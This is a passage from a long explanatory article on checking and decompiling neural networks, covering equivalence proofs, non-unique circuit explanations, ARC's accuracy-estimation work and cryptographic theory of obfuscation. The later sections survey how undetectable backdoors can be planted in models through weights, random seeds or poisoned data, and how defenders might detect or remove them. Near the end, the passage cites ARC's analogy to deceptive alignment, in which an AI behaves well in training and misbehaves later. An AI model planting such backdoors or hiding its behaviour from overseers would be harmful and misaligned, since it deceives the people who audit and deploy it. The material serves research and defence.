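| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The match accuracy that Huang and colleagues report for D-RASP programs comes from a test of this kind.

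In this example, it would be better to try each pair once. That also takes 10,000 runs, and it can't miss the mistake. But most networks have far too many possible inputs for this.

### Why a complete check is hard

For programs in general, no procedure can always decide whether two of them give the same outputs. Suppose one could, and someone wanted to know whether a program Q ever stops. They could write this function:

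```
def f(x):
    run Q
    return 1
```

f is equivalent to a function that just returns 1 if and only if Q stops. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Recurrent networks with unlimited precision and running time can imitate any program, so the same limit applies to them.

A feed-forward ReLU network always stops, so one can in principle check it by going through all its activation patterns. But their number can grow exponentially, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. There is a good reason to doubt that one exists. If the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU neurons can carry out logic:

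```
not x   = 1 - x
x and y = ReLU(x + y - 1)
x or y  = 1 - ReLU(1 - x - y)
```

From these pieces, one can build a network that outputs 1 if its input satisfies a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. This network is equivalent to `return 0` exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast test of equivalence would therefore also be a fast way to solve every such formula, which computer scientists have long sought and mostly believe impossible. (An extra part that penalizes fractional inputs extends the argument to networks that accept any real numbers.)

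A practical example is Jane Street's MD5 network, which is very hard to distinguish from `return 0`. These results concern the worst case, though, and solvers can determine whether the program matches the network for many small networks.

### Several programs for one network

Even a complete check of the outputs doesn't show how the network computes them. With inputs of 0 and 1, the six-weight network outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Neuron a is 1 if only x is 1, and neuron b is 1 if only y is. Three programs describe the last step equally well:

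```
return a or b
return a xor b       (one but not both)
return a + b
```

No input makes both neurons 1, so the programs agree on all four inputs. An intervention can produce the missing case. Running the network on x = 1 and y = 0 gives a = 1 and b = 0. Overwriting b with its value from x = 0 and y = 1 makes both neurons 1, and the network outputs 2. The `xor` program gives 0, `or` gives 1 and `+` gives 2, so only `+` matches. But if the network's users treat any output above 0.5 as a yes, this intervention can't distinguish `or` from `+`.

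Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied the problem more systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate the competing explanations. They tried both finding the circuit, the part of the network that matters for the behaviour, and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the intervention tests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls the relationship between algorithms and circuits "many-to-many".

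### When the mapping does the work

To run an intervention test, a researcher has to specify which activations correspond to which variable in the program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if this mapping can be any function, then under mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network, which makes the test meaningless.

A small example shows how. Suppose a network's first layer only copies two bits, x and y, and later layers compute x xor y. A researcher wrongly claims that the first layer has already computed v = x xor y, and proposes this mapping:

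```
from activations to variables:  v = x xor y,  y = y
from variables to activations:  x = v xor y,  y = y
```

To test the claim, the researcher runs the network on x = 1 and y = 0, so v is 1. Setting v to 0 and translating back gives x = 0 and y = 0, and the network outputs 0, as it should if the claim is true. Every other test of this kind succeeds, even though the first layer computes nothing and the xor comes from the mapping.

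Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. With flexible enough mappings, language models with random weights passed all the intervention tests for an algorithm that works out who receives something in a sentence about two people, even though the models couldn't do the task. In 1993, Kolen raised a similar objection to extracted automata, arguing that their states may come from the observer.

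One reply is to restrict the mapping, for example by requiring v to be a weighted sum of activations. The false claim above then fails, because a weighted sum that is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be 2 for (1, 1), whereas xor gives 0. However, this restriction assumes that a weighted sum can accurately read any variable a network stores. In some networks it cannot, and a researcher who allows only weighted sums would reject a correct account of them. It seems reasonable to require at least that the mapping be much simpler than the computation it is supposed to reveal.

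Another reply is that the right program depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Someone who only wants to predict outputs from ordinary inputs can use any of the three programs above, but someone who plans to overwrite `b` needs `a + b`. Knowing the purpose makes it possible to choose between many rival programs, though several may serve it equally well.

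### Comparing networks without decompiling them

Checking whether two networks run the same program may be easier than identifying that program. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

How many networks implement an interpretation depends on how detailed it is. Every network with the right outputs implements an interpretation that specifies only outputs, while only one circuit implements an interpretation that specifies the complete circuit.

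Their method first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network, judging by how well a linear transformation converts one set into the other. If both networks run the same program, each result should be about equally likely. If they don't, each network should nearly always be closer to its own variant. Each of n rounds makes two comparisons, and s counts how often a network is closer to its variant:

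```
congruity = 1 - |s/n - 1|
```

With 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if the variant is closer in 10 of them, 0.6 if it is closer in 14, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 networks from each program. Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 across the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects broader similarities between algorithms.

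They then compared language models on the task with a sentence about two people. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share a circuit and that models in the Pythia family share a different one. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. But two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

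The method still requires circuit-finding, because someone has to know which parts of the network can change without affecting the task. For the language models, this information came from earlier work on their circuits. A high score also doesn't identify the shared program. Still, this kind of test might help with disputes such as whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms.

### Shorter proofs as evidence of understanding

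*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. The networks are small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 make 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

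A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires knowing something about the mechanism. For example, one could prove that attention always favours the largest number, and that this number's effect on the output outweighs all the others. A proof that the six-weight network computes abs(x − y) needs only three cases, x > y, x < y and x = y, instead of 10,000 pairs. Gross and colleagues therefore measure understanding by how short the proof is and how high an accuracy it guarantees.

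"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 strategies for proving a network's minimum accuracy, using networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that described the network more faithfully gave better guarantees. But shortening a proof usually lowered the accuracy it could guarantee.

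The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each of size 0.1. Without more information about them, a proof must allow for all of them pushing the output in the same direction, for a total error of 10. If their directions are random, the typical total is only about 1. A proof can therefore guarantee little even when the explanation is nearly right.

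Yip and colleagues (2024) later extended the method to the MLP layer of networks that use the pizza algorithm, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They found that each neuron in effect computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate an integral. This let them bound the layer's output without checking every pair of inputs.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its proof runs three times as fast as checking every input and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The team couldn't get any useful guarantee from proofs based only on other researchers' earlier explanations of such networks, which exposed gaps in those explanations.

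### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, asks for an estimate instead of a guarantee. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its structure, rather than by running it on random inputs and counting the mistakes.

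ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest reads two numbers and has two hidden neurons and ten weights. The analysis led ARC to a handmade version that is always right:

```
a1 = ReLU(x0)
b1 = ReLU(-x0)
a2 = ReLU( x1 - a1 + b1)
b2 = ReLU(-x1 + a1 - b1)
score for position 0 = a2 - b2
score for position 1 = b2 - a2
```

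Since a1 − b1 equals x0, a2 and b2 match the two neurons of the six-weight network, and only a2 is above zero when x1 is larger than x0. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the correct answer in that case is position 0, which is what the network outputs.

The trained network is almost the same. The difference between its two scores is a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 change between six regions of possible inputs. The network's answer is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, a0 and a1 should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. This tilts the boundary between the network's answers slightly away from the line x0 = x1, and the network is wrong for inputs between that boundary and the line.

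ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The error rate is therefore the share of directions that fall in the gap:

```
1 / (2 * pi * 2048) = about 1 in 13,000
```

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few steps, while estimating such a low rate from random inputs would take tens of thousands of runs.

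### Counting surprises

An accurate estimate can still depend on unexplained coincidences. ARC tries to measure these in bits, using a method called surprise accounting. A check that had an even chance of coming out the other way adds 1 bit of surprise, and finding two numbers equal to within 1 part in 2,048 (2<sup>11</sup>) adds about 11 bits.

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 bits |
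| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients nearly match in two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Training also selects the weights from many possibilities, and we can measure this selection in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than this number of bits. It thinks a surprise of 40 bits plausibly meets the standard here, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.

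That last step is a judgement, since ARC didn't measure how much selection happened during training. The only firm limit it gives is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. The standard is more useful for ruling out bad explanations. In much deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, so a list of them would contain far more surprise than the weights could account for.

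The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately, and its method for estimating the accuracy was about as efficient as random sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands the network. It also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

### Where the explanation stops

A larger network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain some of its neurons. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, approximately follow these rules:

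```
new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)
new n4 = ReLU(x - n2 - n4)
```

On the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 they work like this:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The sum is the largest number so far (or 0 if all have been negative). Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

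Two other neurons use these values to compute the maximum with one recent number left out, minus the latest input. For the list above, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 1.2, 0.5 and 1.2. These maxima are useful for the task because they drop only when the largest number is left out, which shows where the largest number is and how big the second-largest is.

ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network that computes all ten of these maxima with 22 hidden neurons. It is 99% accurate, but it isn't a decompiled version of the trained network, which has only 16 hidden neurons. The two networks must also disagree on at least 3.7% of inputs, because the handmade one is 3.7 percentage points more accurate. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. Eleven of the 16 fall outside the part it analysed, and most of those have dense connections. ARC also hasn't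 accounted for the errors in its approximations, which are larger for more complicated neurons.

ARC has a good program for the task and a partial account of the network, but neither explains why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 90%.

### Matching random sampling

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. A hundred runs give the accuracy with a typical error of about 2 percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce this to 0.2. Since a method might estimate one network's accuracy correctly by luck, ARC suggests testing it on many copies with random noise added to the weights.

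ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains what would count as reasoning from structure. Suppose an estimator starts with a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. It then runs the network on 100 of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1, but ARC's kind of estimator would have to answer 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because nothing it has found in the network's structure implies that the other inputs also give 1. It can answer 1 only if it has an explanation for the pattern.

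Such explanations could be most valuable for rare events, which random tests tend to miss. ARC gives the example of an AI model that does something catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to find one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the estimates.

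ARC doesn't require people to be able to read the explanation, which could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to produce the estimate. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. An explanation could meet ARC's standard without giving people any source code.

By October 2026, nobody appeared to have met the challenge. Several people had described more of the network's neurons but hadn't used these descriptions to produce a competitive estimate of its accuracy. ARC still calls this kind of estimation for trained networks "challenging, even for tiny models".

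Researchers have made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the averages, covariances and more complicated statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the paper's methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They do especially well on rare events. But they get worse as networks get deeper, and random weights contain no learned algorithm to explain.

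ARC has since opened a contest to improve on these methods. In a personal blog post about it, *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry says careful sampling was still the best approach in the first phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives 17 October 2026 as the deadline for the next phase, which again uses random networks.

ARC hopes to eventually collect the explanation during training, as each piece of structure appears. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist. He sees a less than even chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

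### When somebody knows the answer

Stephen Casper's 2023 puzzles allowed a much simpler check, because he knew the rules he had used to label the training data. One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper provided the network, its accuracy (about 95.6%), and an image of a 1 as a hint.

In a layer of 200 neurons, the solvers found 48 that responded to images resembling the 1 and 31 that responded to images resembling its negative, with light and dark reversed. The other 121 did nothing useful. An image belonged to one class if it was similar enough to either the 1 or its negative, and to the other class otherwise.

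Their written version of this rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images. They also tested the mechanism by replacing each neuron's activation with its activation on another image for which their explanation predicted a similar response. The network kept 93–94% of its labels. An earlier, cruder intervention had misled them. When they set the detectors for the negative image to zero, almost every image moved into the same class. These neurons were normally below zero when they detected nothing, so setting them to zero had the same effect as a detection.

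Casper confirmed that the solvers had found the rule. Their tests alone couldn't have established this, since a somewhat different rule might also have agreed with the network on 96% of images. The rule still doesn't describe the network exactly, because the network's output differs from it on more than 4% of test images.

His other puzzle, a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes, had the opposite outcome. The solvers worked out how the network operated but didn't find the labelling function. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper accepted their solution "with some reservations".

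## Networks built to hide what they compute

Casper and Jane Street wanted people to solve their puzzles, but makers of malware and copy protection want to stop people from understanding their code. They often obfuscate it, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to read. Most of their tricks only slow a reverse engineer down. Cryptographers have asked whether any method could do better, and their answers apply to neural networks too.

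### Perfect obfuscation is impossible

The code of a perfectly obfuscated program would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can obfuscate every program this well.

The idea of the proof fits into two short functions, where `a` and `b` are long random numbers that only the programmer knows:

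```
def C(x): return b if x == a else 0
def D(P): return 1 if P(a) == b else 0
```

C returns 0 for every input except `a`. D takes another program as input, runs it on `a` and checks whether the output is `b`.

Suppose someone wants to know whether they have C or a program that always returns 0. If they can only run it, they would have to guess `a`, which is hopeless. D doesn't help, because it returns 0 for any program they could write without knowing the secret numbers. But if they have the code, they can give it to D, which returns 1 for C and 0 for the other program. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled version of C must still return `b` when D runs it on `a`.

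The full proof combines C and D into one program and extends the argument to circuits, whose inputs have a fixed length. It shows that some programs can't be hidden, but it doesn't rule out hiding others. Websites, for example, routinely store a hash of each password, and someone who steals the hash of a good password still can't work out the password.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Suppose two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input. If someone obfuscates one of them, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which one it was. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

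Suppose a clock network and a pizza network are the same size and produce identical outputs. After obfuscation, nobody could tell which algorithm either network had used. Anyone could still run either one and discover that it adds numbers modulo 59, because obfuscation can't hide what can be learned from the outputs.

For a long time, nobody knew how to achieve even this from assumptions that cryptographers trusted. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai managed it in 2021, and their 2022 version needs three assumptions:

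- It is hard to solve a large system of linear equations when some of the given answers are wrong.
- A certain problem is hard in the algebraic groups that some encryption schemes use.
- A very simple circuit, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random.

Most cryptographers find these assumptions plausible, but nobody has proved them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the method is also far too slow for practical use.

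ReLU neurons can carry out logic operations, so a network can implement any circuit, including an obfuscated one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) converts circuits to networks and back to prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for circuits, it also exists for networks. If the assumptions behind this obfuscation hold, no efficient decompiler can recover the original algorithm from every network.

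This worst-case statement means that someone could deliberately build a network that resists decompilation, but it doesn't establish whether gradient descent ever produces one from ordinary data.

### Four jobs for a defender

Most of the theory about networks that hide something concerns backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly arranges for the model to approve any application after a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. It then sells applicants the changes they need.

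The bank might want to do any of four things:

- notice that the model has a backdoor
- find a trigger, meaning an input that activates it
- explain the mechanism
- remove the backdoor

Being able to do one of these doesn't mean being able to do the others, though people often confuse them. For example, Alex could explain how the MD5 network recognized its secret text long before he found the text.

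Random testing is very unlikely to achieve any of them. If the trigger is one particular string of 128 bits, there are 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A computer that had tested a trillion random strings every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in 800 million chance of finding the right one. Measuring the model's accuracy on the bank's past applications would be no more useful, because the trigger would almost certainly not be among them.

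### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One trains a model and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. They then distinguish two levels of secrecy:

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can distinguish it from an honestly trained one.
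- It is white-box undetectable if this is true even of an algorithm that receives the complete model, including all the weights.

Their black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any one-way function. Only the owner of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

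This remains true for someone who has the weights. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, so a good decompiler might well find it. The bank would then know that the model had a backdoor and how it worked, but still couldn't produce a trigger.

Their white-box theorem is much narrower. It covers random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, its neurons apply a cosine, and training sets only the output weights. The attacker follows the prescribed training on the prescribed data, but uses random numbers that contain a hidden pattern.

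The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Such problems also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proof shows that a detector could be used to solve them. Suppose someone had a detector and a batch of numbers that were either truly random or contained the pattern. They could use the numbers as the first layer, train the rest of the network as usual and run the detector. The result would show which kind of numbers they had. Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that telling the two kinds apart is at least as hard as solving the lattice problems.

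A similar theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements.

The two main theorems protect against different things:

| Job | Signature backdoor | Lattice backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice it | Infeasible by queries, but may be possible from the weights | Infeasible even from the weights |
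| Find a trigger | Infeasible even from the weights | Infeasible to find the secret key, but other small changes can also flip the answer |
| Explain it | May be possible from the weights | Infeasible, since an explanation would reveal the backdoor |
| Remove it | Possible if one can find the check | Sometimes possible without noticing it |

Bogdanov and colleagues report that people without the key can efficiently find other small changes at least as powerful as the secret one. Unlike the signature backdoor, the lattice backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who learns how one input was changed can change others in the same way.

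More training does not always remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that its outputs stay exactly the same but gradient descent never changes it. An owner would probably notice that training had no effect, which would be a good reason to distrust the network.

### Obfuscating larger networks

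The white-box theorem relies on a feature that most networks lack. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it needs a single layer whose honest weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution that a pre-trained network's weights come from, so it isn't clear what an innocent network should look like. (According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the same paper obtains an undetectability result for pre-trained image classifiers, but under different assumptions.)

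Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't solve the problem by itself. It hides which of two equivalent programs someone started with, but an obfuscated network would look nothing like one that came straight from training. An auditor might not understand the network, but could easily see that someone had obfuscated it.

Kalavasis and colleagues get around this by assuming that honest companies also obfuscate their networks before releasing them, to protect trade secrets and private training data. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest company can then add a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and can't be copied. This works for any training method, as long as the company obfuscates the network afterward. They extend the result to language models with an additional assumption from steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text.

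They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". The assumption about honest companies may be the bigger limitation, because no major developer releases obfuscated networks. A customer who wants to inspect a network can also refuse an obfuscated one. The theorem is a good reason to refuse, since it shows that having such a network's weights may be of little use.

### A backdoor that decompiling would not reveal

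In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that doesn't require obfuscation. It has three conditions:

- The first layer must be random, compress its input into fewer numbers and stay fixed during training.
- The remaining layers may not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

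For any input, this backdoor lets its owner produce a different input that the network maps to almost the same output, though it doesn't let the owner choose the answer. The two inputs are called a collision. If a company used the outputs to recognize images, a collision could make it mistake one image for another. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the key can efficiently find collisions nearly as close. The owner's advantage grows exponentially with n/m, where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the number of outputs.

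The tampering is also statistically undetectable, which means that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. The backdoored and honest networks come from distributions that differ by an amount of roughly

```
sqrt(m/n)
```

ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, this is 0.01. Someone who had to guess whether a network was honest, with even odds at the start, would be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

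An auditor with unlimited computing power could find collisions, but honestly trained networks of this kind contain them too, so finding one wouldn't show that anybody had planted it. The important difference between an attacker and an honest trainer is what they know. Even a perfect decompilation would give an auditor almost no evidence of tampering, because almost any network the attacker produces could equally well have come from honest training.

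The paper's experiments are less conclusive than its theorem. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the first layer compresses 784 numbers into 256. The formula then gives about 0.57, so a guess could be right up to 79% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues haven't calculated the true figure for this network. In tests on a single layer, the planted collision was hundreds of millions of times closer than the best one that three general search methods found. But those tests used stronger backdoors than the statistical guarantee covers. Bogdanov and colleagues think these stronger backdoors are plausibly still undetectable in practice.

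They also suggest a harmless use, in which a company could prove that it trained a network by revealing a collision that nobody else could have found.

### Removing a backdoor without noticing it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 theorems, has compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

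One such method adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this blocks backdoors triggered by small enough changes to the input, provided the correct answers vary smoothly. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use an older idea from computer science, program self-correction. Suppose a program is supposed to add and subtract modulo 100, but someone has rigged its answer to 36 + 59. A user can pick a random number, say 82, and ask three other questions instead:

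```
36 + 82 = 18
59 - 82 = 77
18 + 77 = 95
```

The user gets the correct answer without ever asking the rigged question. In the paper's version, the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions. The chance that at least one of three answers is wrong is therefore at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

A cleverer attacker could rig every sum that includes 36. The paper's methods for machine learning models therefore query the model on inputs that are related to each other but individually look like ordinary random inputs. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs will get most of these right, even if the attacker has corrupted everything near the input that matters.

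This works only if the correct answers have a structure that lets the user combine them, as in addition. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for tasks whose answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Their results hold for any model, however an attacker built it, and don't require access to its weights.

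Nobody knows a comparable rule for language models that would let us work out the right answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such defences could eventually work on real models. Even if the defences work, they won't help anyone understand the model.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

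A defender may also not need to find a trigger in advance if it is possible to recognize one when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this at ARC as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all inputs.
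4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could swap the original and backdoored functions, and there would be no way to tell which was which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by relearning the function. Suppose the suspect function differs from the original on one input in 10,000. The defender labels 1,000 random inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question, then repeats this with many new samples. About 90% of the samples contain no altered answers, so their predictions usually match the original function. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

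Whether this defence works depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is reliable only when the share of altered inputs is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If the class is too flexible, 1,000 examples aren't enough to predict the next answer.

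The same method works for a defender with limited computing power if the class is efficiently learnable. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and the attacker may use any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This holds even though the defender has the complete circuit and, in half of the games, the trigger. It is perhaps the clearest case in which complete access to a program doesn't help someone understand what it is doing.

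Decision trees show how reading a program can be better than relearning it. An input of random bits has about a one in a million (1/2<sup>20</sup>) chance of reaching a particular leaf, or endpoint, that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep. If the tree has only 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs can reach leaves that deep. An attacker who wants to change very few answers has to hide the change in a deep leaf, so the defender can reject any input that ends up in one. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

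Christiano and colleagues would like similar defences for other kinds of program, but don't know whether any exist for shallow circuits. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that ARC cares about the problem because an AI system might behave well during training in order to misbehave later, much like a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered. ARC acknowledges that its results are relevant only to the extent that this analogy holds. For instance, no attacker would choose the AI system's weights, so the theorem about obfuscated circuits may be too pessimistic.

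### Backdoors planted through training data

Many attackers can't write the weights or control the random numbers. They can only poison the training data, such as by adding examples that pair a secret phrase with a harmful answer. Kaneko argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that these attackers can't achieve the secrecy described above.

If training on labelled examples makes a network follow a secret rule for recognizing triggers, the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples. The theorem requires that the rule influence training only through the labels. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' white-box attacker tampers with the random numbers instead, so the two results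 don't conflict.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and half of all possible lists were triggers. In the easy version, the rule for triggers depended on the number at one secret position. In the hard version, it combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table shows how often the attacker's and defender's models were right after training on 10,000 triggers and 10,000 other lists.

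| Secret rule | Attacker, on training lists | Attacker, on new lists | Defender, on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorized many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The defender also failed, but there was no working backdoor to find. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so although ordinary training can't learn the rule, other algorithms might.

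The paper's title could easily give defenders too much confidence. Kaneko assumes that defenders already have a representative set of triggers, labelled as such. A fixed 128-bit string is trivial to learn from examples that contain it, and poisoning may well be able to install it as a trigger, but a defender who has never seen it must rely on random testing. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns only reconstructing the rule, and that noticing a backdoor, finding one trigger and removing the behaviour are separate problems.

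Defenders can sometimes get examples from the model itself. Kaneko studied backdoors that required up to ten particular strings to appear together, and used an existing tool to search the model for likely triggers. The tool supplied good enough examples for backdoors with up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten.

### Networks that nobody tried to obfuscate

All the undetectable backdoors above require someone to choose weights, random numbers or a whole circuit using a secret. Nobody does this for an ordinary network, which leaves open whether training could produce something similar by accident.

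There are good reasons to doubt that gradient descent would produce such a network. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that cryptography nearly always depends on careful design, and that small changes can destroy its security. Gradient descent works by making many small changes, each of which has to improve the result a little. A hash function allows no such gradual improvement, as the solver of the MD5 network found, and Kaneko's models couldn't learn the hard rule even from thousands of examples.

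Bogdanov and colleagues also provide the best evidence on the other side. Their collisions exist in every network that meets their conditions, including honestly built ones, and no efficient algorithm can find them if the lattice assumptions hold. So a network can contain cryptographic hardness that nobody put there. But this hardness comes from a layer that stays random, not from anything the network has learned. It also makes certain inputs hard to find, which is different from making the network's algorithm hard to explain. Listing a random layer's weights and saying that they are random describes the layer completely.

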